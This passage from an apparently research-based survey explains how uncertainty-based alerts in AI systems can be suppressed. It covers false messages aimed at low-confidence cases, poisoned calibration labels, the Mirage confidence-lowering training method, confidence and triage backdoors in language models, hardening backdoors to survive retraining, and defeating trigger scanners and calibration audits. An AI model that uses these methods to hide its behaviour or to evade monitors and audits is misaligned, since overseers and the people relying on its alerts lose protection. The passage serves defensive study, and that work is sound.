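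A selective attacker is harder to notice. This attacker first sends ordinary questions to find the 10% of cases where the system is least confident, then plants false messages only on those. Coverage of the chosen cases fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator could easily miss the overall drop, especially since measuring coverage requires the true answers, which may arrive late or never. Coverage of the chosen cases fell nearly as much when the attacker saw only the size of each set (37.9 points) or picked cases with a separate model (36.4 points). When the attacker picked 10% of cases at random, coverage of those cases fell by 14.3 points.

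An attacker can choose the cases this way without knowing the right answers, but must still name a wrong answer in the messages. Someone hiding an intrusion can do this because they know that "benign" is wrong.

The system in these tests acts on its own when the set has one answer and calls a person when the set has two or more. Hu and Su took the cases where the messages changed the top answer from right to wrong and counted how often the set then contained only the wrong answer. The table gives the results for one group of messages, in which one of the six speakers also had an official title.

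| Model | Overall coverage under pressure | Coverage of low-confidence cases, alone → under pressure | Flipped cases in which the system acted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models pooled | 75.7% | 87.3% → 47.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.1% | 86.6% → 70.6% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 86.7% → 76.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 87.7% → 69.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 87.0% → 36.3% | 28.7% |
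| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0% | 87.2% → 30.3% | 71.4% |

Pooling gave limited protection because all four models read the same messages and moved in the same direction. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, was also the most confident when it worked alone, but confidence is a poor guide to how well a model resists false messages. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally confident alone, yet the false messages lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.15 in Gemma and by 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. A buyer would have to test the models with false messages to see this difference.

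This run used only 300 questions, half of them for calibration, which left about 150 test cases, including about 15 in the low-confidence group. Coverage in that group varied by about 20 points from one random split to another. The messages flipped about 64 cases in a typical split, so 12.1% of them is about eight cases. New sets of messages gave similar rates, averaging 13.5% with the official title and 15.8% without it, so the failure is well supported, though its size is uncertain.

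Under pressure, the pooled system acted alone in only 9.2% of cases, or about 14, so the attacker's eight cases made up roughly half of its unsupervised decisions.

### Why recalibrating under pressure costs so much automation

Coverage returns to 90.0% if the engineers calibrate on answers that the models gave under the same false messages, because the calibration cases are again exchangeable with the attacked ones. The messages lower the probabilities of the right answers and so raise their scores, which loosens the threshold. Coverage of the low-confidence group rises to 83.9%, and the system acts on the wrong answer in 2.6% of flipped cases instead of 12.1%.

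The models are as easy to mislead under the new threshold as under the original one. The new threshold keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.009, down from 0.103, so the average set under pressure grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system can act alone only if three of the four answers each have a probability below 0.009. It acted alone in 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% under the original threshold without interference.

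That comparison combines two changes. The false messages cut the automatic share from 44.6% to 9.2%, and the new threshold cut it further to 3.6%. Still, a system that sends more than 96% of its attacked cases to people automates little, and the engineers would need to know in advance what the attacker's messages look like.

The tests used only multiple-choice questions, open models now well behind the strongest ones, and one scoring rule. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities of the more likely answers before deciding which to include. With that rule, the system never acted on the wrong answer, but only because its sets nearly always contained all four options. Even without false messages, it acted alone in only 4.5% of cases. None of the questions involved a physical hazard, and Hu and Su did not run the attack inside a deployed system.

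### What each repair assumes about the attacker

Calibrating on attacked data is more practical when engineers can roughly predict the attack. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies this for images. It assumes that the attacker can change each image only by a limited amount, and that the engineers know roughly what that limit is. The engineers attack their own calibration images at that strength before setting the threshold. The stronger this calibration attack, the higher the coverage later.

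If the real attack is weaker than expected, coverage ends up above the target and the sets are larger than necessary. If it is stronger, coverage falls short. Qian and Xing therefore aim for a band, such as 88–92% for a 90% target, and calculate the range of attack strengths over which coverage stays inside it. The length of that range is approximately

β / (‖∇f‖ · g)

where β is the tolerance (2 percentage points in this example), ‖∇f‖ measures how sharply the model's probability responds to a change in the image, and g is the density of cases near the threshold. A more sensitive model thus has a narrower safe range.

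Their experiments support the general pattern but used only a single-step attack. Zeng and colleagues' results on ensembles showed that such attacks can mislead testers.

Li tested a similar repair on language models trained to classify network traffic. The attacker can alter only some fields of a traffic record, such as the number of packets sent. In the first test, the changes were drawn at random from a distribution that the engineers knew. The table gives coverage for a 95% target with the smaller of two attack budgets. Reweighting, the standard remedy for a shift in the data, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

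| Dataset | Threshold from clean traffic | Reweighted calibration cases | Calibration on altered traffic | True label still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% | 32.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% | 14.8% |

Calibrating on altered traffic restored coverage every time, but the sets stayed close to one label only on HIKARI-2021. On CIC-IDS-2018, the average set contained 4.2 of the five possible labels, which made it almost useless to an analyst. The last column explains the difference, because a threshold low enough to include the true label also includes every label that the model ranks above it.

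Reweighting would not help against Hu and Su's attack, because it compares old questions with new ones and the attack leaves the questions unchanged. Engineers could count the messages as part of the input, but the attacker can rewrite the messages whenever the engineers update the weights.

Li's next attacker tried 20 changes to each record, read the target model's scores, and kept the change that most reduced the probability of the true label, rather than choosing one at random. Coverage fell to about 87% for one model and 76–79% for another, even though both had been calibrated on altered traffic. An attacker who tuned the changes on a separate model hardly reduced coverage. Hiding the scores from outsiders therefore seems worthwhile, although it doesn't restore the guarantee.

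Li's other repair removes from the model's input every field that the attacker can alter, along with any field calculated from one, such as a packet rate. The attack then cannot change the input, so the guarantee holds exactly. On RT-IoT2022, the 20-try attack reduced the full model's coverage to below 1%, but none of 180 attempts changed the restricted model's input. The restricted model was 7 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary traffic.

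The 180 failures confirm that Li removed the right fields from the program, but they aren't independent evidence of security, because the simulated attacker could change only fields that the model no longer read. The guarantee holds only if attackers can't change the five fields that Li kept. One of these is the duration of the connection, which a real attacker could presumably change by closing it early.

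Certified methods assume less about the attacker's strategy. They allow any change to the input up to a fixed size, however cleverly the attacker chooses it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, build on a technique called randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input (10,000 in their experiments) and averages the results. Because the noise blurs small differences, the average can't change abruptly. If p is the average probability of an answer, r the largest allowed change and σ the standard deviation of the noise, then no permitted attack can hide an original average greater than

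p_max = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system keeps an answer if p_max reaches the threshold.

With r at 0.125 and σ at 0.25, an observed average of 0.30 could have been as high as 0.49 before the attack. If the hospital monitor's threshold of 0.35 applied to averages like these, "deteriorating" would stay in the set for any average down to 0.19. The monitor would still send a nurse to the patient whose probability an attacker had pushed to 0.34, but it would also send one to many patients who are probably stable. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this problem by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average, which gives a tighter limit and smaller sets.

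The limit on the size of a change has to match what the attacker can do. Qian and Xing report that an earlier smoothing method lost coverage on small colour photographs when the attacker could change every colour value by 8/255. Smoothing limits the total length of the change, and changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, about 14 times the radius in the example above. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers, 2024) avoids this mismatch by calculating the possible range of the network's outputs directly, which works for several ways of measuring a change.

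Other methods accept a weaker guarantee to save time or keep the sets small:

- *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. It guarantees coverage of attacked cases on average, whereas earlier methods guarantee that each case covered before an attack stays covered.
- Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, protect against most changes near an input. That may be enough for sensor noise, but an attacker will look for the exceptions.
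- *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) includes a way to leave the ordinary sets alone and calculate how far an attack of any given size could reduce their coverage.

The last option suits an operator who can't handle more escalations but wants to know the risk. None of these limits fits Hu and Su's attack well, because six false messages are not a small change to a numerical input.

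Larger prediction sets also help only systems that call in a person when uncertainty is high, because they trigger those calls more often. If a system instead shows an alert only when the hazard is the sole answer in the set, enlarging the sets can suppress valid alerts that used to appear.

### Tampering with the calibration cases

An attacker who can alter the calibration cases can suppress an alert without changing the new case. In the ten-patient example, the last patient's true answer had a probability of only 0.20. If an attacker changes that patient's label to the other answer, which had a probability of 0.80, the patient's score falls from 0.80 to 0.20. The ninth-lowest score is then 0.40, so the set includes only answers with a probability of at least 0.60. The patient with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 now gets the single answer "stable", so the system doesn't call a nurse. Coverage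 for new patients falls from 9/11 to 8/11, or 73%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, using calibration sets of 100 to 150 images. Changing one well-chosen label reduced coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. Random labelling mistakes are much less harmful, according to earlier work they cite. To defend against the attack, they consider every way someone could have changed up to k labels and use the most cautious resulting threshold. This kept coverage at about 90% under attack. On clean data, with k at 2, the average set grew modestly, from 1.41 to 1.62 labels.

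In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) also allow the attacker to add and delete cases. They divide the calibration cases into separate groups, calculate a set of answers from each group, and keep an answer only if enough of the sets include it. Changing one label affects only one group. Using 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups, they proved that more than 93% of the final sets would lose no answers if an attacker tampered with four images.

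With 22 groups and a 90% target, their formula keeps an answer if at least 18 groups include it. An answer that all 22 include stays in the set after losing four votes but not five, so this arrangement can guarantee protection against at most four lost votes. The average set also contained only 0.94 answers, so at least 6% of the sets were empty and had no answer to remove. Li's rule would send those cases to a person, but a rule that escalates only sets with two or more answers would need a separate provision for empty sets.

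Both defences assume that the attacker can alter only a limited number of cases. This is reasonable if many people supply the labels and one of them is dishonest. Neither defence protects against someone who can replace the whole calibration file, or against an administrator who can edit the threshold without altering any cases.

Scholten and Günnemann explain that poisoned training data can't reduce overall coverage while the calibration cases remain exchangeable with new ones, because calibration measures the finished model, including its flaws. Poisoning can still change individual prediction sets. With four poisoned training images, only 34% of the sets were provably safe from losing an answer. The coverage guarantee can fail, however, if the attacker knows the calibration cases and trains the model to behave differently on them. A supplier who provides both the model and its calibration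 data could do this.

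## Suppression built into the model during training

A supplier who trains a model can build low confidence into the model itself without touching the calibration cases. Nobody then has to alter a reading or write text into a log when the hazard occurs. Mirage, the training method from Rabanser and colleagues, lowers confidence for a chosen region of inputs and leaves the predicted labels correct. In their example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its model uncertain about those people, which sends them into a review slow and demanding enough to deter many of them.

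The paper is about denying service to people, and none of its experiments involves an alarm. Applying its findings to alerts is a small inference, because the lender's rule and a confidence filter both compare the model's highest probability with a threshold.

### How Mirage works

The model's owner trains an ordinary model, calibrates it with temperature scaling, and then trains it further with a loss that has two parts. For cases outside the chosen region, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards confidence in the true class y:

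L = −ln f(y)

For cases inside the region, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities f and a target t:

L = Σ f(ℓ) ln[f(ℓ) / t(ℓ)]

The sum runs over all classes ℓ, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the target. With C classes, the target probability for the true class is

t(y) = ε + (1 − ε)/C

and each of the other classes gets (1 − ε)/C. The owner chooses ε, which sets how far the true class stays ahead of the others.

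For the two-class hospital monitor with ε at 0.15, the target probabilities are 0.575 for the true class and 0.425 for the other. A deteriorating patient previously flagged with 0.88 confidence now adds 0.22 to the loss, and training removes that penalty by pushing the monitor's confidence down to 0.575. The monitor still correctly predicts deterioration, but a confidence filter set at 0.80 drops the alert. An uncertainty alarm set at 0.50 nats would, however, call a nurse, because the entropy is now 0.68 nats.

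The hospital can't undo the suppression by recalibrating the whole model. A temperature of 0.22 would bring the affected patients' confidence scores back up to about 0.80, but it would also turn every unmanipulated score of 0.65 into 0.94.

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on two image datasets and two tabular datasets of personal data. The last column gives the gap between accuracy and confidence in the confidence bin that Mirage targeted.

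| Dataset and targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace, white men | 22.9% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit, under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
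| Adult, married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy hardly moved, even within the targeted groups. On willows it rose from 91.98% to 92.15%, so an auditor who compared accuracy group by group would also have missed the change.

Lowering the model's confidence on willows could account for only about 0.01 of the 0.116 rise in expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100, because willows make up 1% of the test pictures and ECE is an average over all predictions. Confidence on other pictures must have changed as well, perhaps because the extra training undid the temperature scaling. If so, an owner could hide much of the rise by recalibrating afterwards, though the error of 0.58 in the targeted bin would be harder to hide.

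### Changing the scores in one region only

Mirage relies on training, which also affects nearby cases. Rabanser and colleagues also prove a lemma showing that the owner can avoid this side effect. The owner picks a range for each of several inputs, such as an age between 60 and 70 and a heart rate between 90 and 110. The owner can then build a network that adds any chosen non-negative amounts to the raw outputs for cases within all those ranges and leaves the raw outputs for all other cases exactly the same.

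The proof constructs the network. For each chosen input, one small group of neurons produces a signal when the value is above the lower bound, and another does so when it is below the upper bound. A separate neuron responds only when both signals are present. Other neurons carry its response unchanged to the last layer, which scales it to the amount the owner wants to add to each class.

In the hospital monitor, adding 1.69 to the raw output for "stable" would lower the model's confidence in a correct "deteriorating" prediction from 0.88 to 0.575. The same addition would raise its confidence in a wrong "stable" prediction from 0.70 to 0.93 and reduce the entropy from 0.61 to 0.26 nats. One change could therefore push a correct alert below a confidence filter's threshold and also prevent the uncertainty alarm from going off for a patient the model had misjudged. Rabanser's thesis lists both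 hiding errors and denying service as aims of such manipulation, although the Mirage experiments only increase uncertainty.

A fixed addition doesn't protect the labels. A patient in the same region with a correct 0.60 for "deteriorating" would drop to 0.22 and become a new error. Finer control needs more neurons, and Rabanser and colleagues consider the construction too cumbersome for practical use. It matters mainly for auditing, because a supplier can prove that a score came from the model's weights even if those weights were built to produce a false score.

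### Auditing a model without seeing it

To counter Mirage, they propose Confidential Guardian, a calibration audit for models that the supplier wants to keep secret. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The supplier first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model, so it can't swap in another one during the audit. For each reference case, the supplier proves that the probabilities came from the committed model. It then proves that it sorted the cases into the right confidence bins and that the gap between accuracy and confidence in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

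On Credit, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop, so the 9,000 cases in that test would need about an hour and 25 gigabytes. On UTKFace, it would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, or 18 days and 6 terabytes for 4,741 faces. Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several computers or using fewer reference cases. Using fewer cases would weaken the audit, because its main limit is that the reference data must cover the affected region. Detection became less reliable as they removed more of the targeted cases from that data.

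Adequate coverage may still not be enough for a two-class alarm. The willows stood out on CIFAR-100 because their target confidence was 0.19, which a 20-class model with 84% accuracy probably assigns to few other pictures. In a two-class model, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the manipulated cases are mixed in with cases that are uncertain without manipulation. The two-class datasets, Credit and Adult, had the smallest errors in the targeted bin.

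Suppose Mirage had lowered the confidence of twenty correct predictions of deterioration from 0.88 to 0.575 in the earlier table of 1,000 invented predictions by the hospital monitor. The 0.5–0.6 bin would hold 120 predictions with an average confidence of 0.55, and 75 of them would be right, leaving a gap of 0.07. Before the change, the monitor already had a gap of 0.06 in its top bin. An auditor would therefore pass both versions with a limit of 0.08 and fail both with a limit of 0.05. Overall ECE would rise only from 0.047 to 0.058. The auditor would find a gap of more than 0.4 by checking those twenty patients separately, but would have to know which group to check.

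The supplier can also make the change smaller. The table shows what different values of ε did on Credit.

| ε | Target for the true class | Accuracy in the targeted group | ECE | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Mirage | – | 93.6% | 0.009 | – |
| 0 | 0.50 | 51.3% | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 93.7% | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 93.7% | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 93.9% | 0.015 | 0.04 |

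At ε = 0, nothing favours the true class and the labels flip. Above that, a larger ε makes Mirage harder to detect but also makes the model's confidence for targeted people overlap more with its confidence for everyone else, which Rabanser and colleagues regard as a natural limit on the attack. But a supplier who knows the filter's threshold only has to push confidence below it. With a threshold of 0.80, a target of 0.75 drops the alert about as well as 0.60 and leaves a smaller error for the auditor to find, although ordinary variation would carry more cases back over the threshold.

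A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since models become miscalibrated for many innocent reasons. A passed audit covers only the reference cases and the model the supplier cryptographically committed to. The supplier could run a different model on the ward unless it also proved that each live score came from the committed model. A hospital that holds the model file needs no cryptography and avoids this problem, because it can measure the calibration of the model it runs. It would still need cases from the affected region of inputs.

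### Backdoors that change only the confidence

Mirage requires control of training and affects naturally occurring inputs. An outsider who publishes a tampered model, or gets poisoned examples into someone else's training data, may prefer a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Most backdoors change the model's answer, but Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built one that changes the model's confidence and is designed to keep the answer the same. They believed it was the first backdoor to target a language model's confidence.

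Researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The trigger was a short inserted phrase, a small change of wording before the answer, or a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style. One part of the loss pushed the answer probabilities towards an even spread when the trigger was present. The other part trained the model to keep the answers it had given before the attack. The inserted phrase succeeded on 100% of test questions for three of the models and 97.2% for the fourth.

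Those rates count any rise in uncertainty, however small, as a success, so they don't show how often a trigger would push an alert below a filter's threshold. Even a harmless phrase would raise the uncertainty on some questions. This matters most for the weaker results, such as 57.2% for Mistral-7B on medical questions, a subject the poisoned training set didn't include. The other three models still had high rates on medical questions.

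*Uncertainty is Fragile* also reports three attempts to remove the backdoor from Mistral-7B. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%. Deleting words that made the prompt look unnatural left it at 98%, and setting the 20% of parameters closest to zero to zero left it at 76.8%. The 100% figure is hard to interpret because, under the same scoring rule, every question could still have counted as a success even if clean training had shrunk the average rise in uncertainty by nine tenths.

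Later work has mostly returned to backdoors that change the answer. *CUBA* (2025) describes one for image classifiers that spreads the model's confidence evenly over a set of classes chosen by the attacker, with the aim of causing errors across that set. Testing accuracy on inputs with the trigger would expose this backdoor, but not one that keeps the answer correct.

### Triage models trained to dismiss one user's alerts

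Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested a backdoor designed to suppress valid alerts. In their scenario, a security team at a critical-infrastructure operator replaces its triage model with a fine-tuned version that scored better on a benchmark. Someone has trained that version to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

They built a synthetic set of 1,000 alerts about suspicious programs, 150 of them malicious. They poisoned it by adding 100 malicious alerts from Alice, labeled "benign". They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, both small open models, and tested them on another 100 malicious alerts from Alice.

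| Model | Training | Accuracy on the general test set | Alice's malicious alerts called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean alerts | 96% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean alerts | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result a perfect, reliable backdoor, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7% and the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%, which add up to 100%. This would happen if the untuned model called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. In that case, the poisoned models would have dismissed Alice's alerts because they dismissed everyone's. The number of malicious alerts they caught from other users would settle the question, but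 the paper doesn't report it.

Either explanation would be bad for the security team. Most of the test alerts were harmless, so even a model that missed every attack would have looked more than four times as good as the untuned one. The clean Qwen model also missed 71% of Alice's attacks, so a team couldn't conclude from a high miss rate that someone had poisoned its model.

The experiment needed only 100 poisoned alerts, and attacks on much larger models may not need many more. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow.

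### Does retraining remove a backdoor?

A hospital or security team that downloads a model will often train it further on its own data. The best current evidence on whether this helps remove a backdoor comes from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They backdoored coding agents so that a planted comment triggered a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks.

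The table shows the share of 100 triggered cases in which the agent issued the malicious command. In the hardened versions, the attacker had prepared the backdoor to survive retraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor as planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
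| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the conversation, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 cases, a change of that size could be due to chance. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the success rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not bring it to zero.

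Zhan and colleagues explain the survival of some backdoors with a first-order approximation. Let B be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works reliably, and let g be the gradient of the developer's own loss. One clean training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, and the backdoor's loss becomes approximately

B(θ − ηg) ≈ B(θ) − η ∇B · g

A backdoor lasts longer if B starts very low, or if ∇B · g is not strongly negative, meaning that training on the ordinary task doesn't strongly counteract the backdoor. The hardened versions start with a lower B and have a less negative ∇B · g. The attacker built them without the developer's training data, knowing only the type of task and the software that runs the agent.

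Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of benchmark tasks, so the hardening didn't reduce its ability. But planting the backdoor cut the share of tasks the largest model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop a developer would notice by running the backdoored release alongside the clean original.

Cutting a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% helps more against alert suppression than against credential theft. A thief needs the trigger to work only once, and failed attempts may leave no visible trace. An intruder whose trigger fails four times out of five sends most of the alerts to an analyst. A hardened backdoor that still works 74% of the time would suppress most of them. These results come from coding agents, and it is unknown whether a backdoor on confidence or on triage verdicts would weaken at the same rate.

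Other studies agree that the type of backdoor matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that switch off a model's refusal of harmful requests. Those with a short trigger nearly disappeared after one round of safety training, but those with an extended trigger survived several rounds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. It points to a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that removed them better in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. A team that can choose its base model would do better to fine-tune one from a trusted source than to rely on cleaning an untrusted one.

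### Scanning a model for a hidden trigger

Finding the trigger would let a team test the model directly, but there are far too many possible phrases to try one by one. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised during training, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models in the test, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

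The 41 models had backdoors with a fixed output. A trigger may escape detection if it depends on context or if the attacker has trained the model to ignore its near variants. How common such models are affects how easily a tester could find a backdoor by chance. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Zhan and colleagues found that position mattered a good deal. Their retrained 7-billion-parameter agent responded to 20% of triggers in random places and 2% of those in the first possible place.

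*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for phrases related to a backdoor's trigger instead of its exact words. For a model that turned hostile when a prompt began with a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, so an investigator would get a useful lead but would still have to find the marker.

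All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights alone. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens, so the raw ranking is almost useless. Khilar therefore trains a few clean models from that base and converts each token's score s into

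z = (s − m) / d

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean models. The token with the highest z is the suspect. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method put "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method detected none of the triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs did not change. The models also had well under a billion parameters, and Khilar cites a conclusion from TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, that analysing weights works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones.

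Detecting traces of a trigger doesn't guarantee that the backdoor can be removed. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that Khilar's method examines were restored to their original values.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the trainer of many kinds of feedforward network can plant a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. In a hospital monitor, that might allow a dangerous set of readings to score like a harmless one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders a more hopeful result when the attacker can only poison training labels. If the attacker can train a model to recognise triggers from poisoned examples,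 the rule for recognising them is learnable, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled triggers as the attacker used can learn it too.

The two results are compatible because a trainer can set the weights directly and someone who poisons labels can't. The defender in Kaneko's result also needs examples of the trigger, which a hospital or security team is unlikely to have before an incident.

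The backdoors in these scanning tests all changed what the model wrote. A backdoor that lowers only the confidence of a correct alert produces no strange output for a scanner to find, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a confidence filter is safe. The calibration audit examines confidence, but it could detect such a backdoor only if its reference cases contained the trigger.

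## Thresholds, filters and updates that hide warnings by mistake

Routine maintenance can make a confidence filter drop correct alerts even when nobody has planted a backdoor or falsified a reading. Often the model still ranks patients in the same order of risk but gives them different scores, so tests of accuracy and ranking don't detect the problem.

### A calibration step that pushes alerts below the filter

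Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest of the calibration methods they compared, and often the most effective. In a two-class model, the scaled confidence depends only on the temperature T and the gap g between the two raw outputs:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose the hospital monitor's raw output for "deteriorating" is 2 points higher than its output for "stable". With T at 1, the probability of deterioration is 0.88, and the alert passes a filter set at 0.80. If engineers decide the monitor is overconfident and raise T to 2, the gap shrinks to 1, the probability falls to 0.73, and the filter drops the alert.

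The prediction is still "deteriorating", so accuracy stays the same. AUROC, which here compares the risks of deteriorating and stable patients, also stays the same because dividing every gap by 2 keeps the patients in the same order. The table shows five invented patients, all deteriorating.

| Raw gap | Confidence, T = 1 | Shown at 0.80? | Confidence, T = 2 | Shown at 0.80? | Shown at 0.667? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
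| 3.5 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.73 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes | 0.68 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | No | 0.62 | No | No |

Engineers can keep the same alerts by adjusting the threshold when they change the temperature. A threshold of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Halving the gap between the two logits takes the square root of the odds, so the matching threshold is 2 to 1, or 0.667. If they leave the threshold at 0.80, the filter passes only alerts that would have scored at least 0.94 before the change.

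The new temperature may well be correct. If 73% of such alerts turn out to be real, 0.73 is the better estimate and the expected calibration error (ECE) falls. The mistake is keeping a threshold chosen for the old scale.

A temperature below 1 can instead silence an alarm that sounds when uncertainty is high. The monitor wrongly calls the patient stable with probability 0.70, and a T of 0.5 raises that probability to 0.84. Entropy then falls from 0.61 to 0.43 nats, so an alarm set to sound above 0.50 nats no longer does.

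With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change which cases rank as most confident. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes in which image A has the highest confidence, 0.45, and image B has 0.40. At a temperature of 0.3, B has the highest confidence, 0.77, and A has 0.59. B gains more because its most likely class is twice as probable as any other, while A's two most likely classes are almost equally probable. A system that showed an operator only its most confident alert would show B instead of A after recalibration.

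*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) mentions a version of the method that fits a separate temperature for each class. In the hospital monitor, that could lower the confidence of every "deteriorating" prediction without changing the "stable" ones. An insider could do this to hide one kind of hazard, and the change would look like ordinary calibration.

### Old thresholds on new models and sensors

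A two-class prediction changes only when the gap between the two logits crosses zero, but a filter with a confidence threshold of 0.80 drops an alert when the gap falls below 1.39. An update that shifts the gaps slightly can therefore remove alerts without changing any prediction.

A retrained monitor might make fewer errors than the old version and still be less confident when it is right, so valid alerts can fall below the existing threshold. According to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI models for antimicrobial resistance, staff can safely use an uncalibrated model at a fixed threshold if someone has measured its sensitivity and specificity there on outside data. But they can't choose a threshold by assuming that a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk. After retraining, the earlier measurements no longer justify the threshold because they describe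 a different model.

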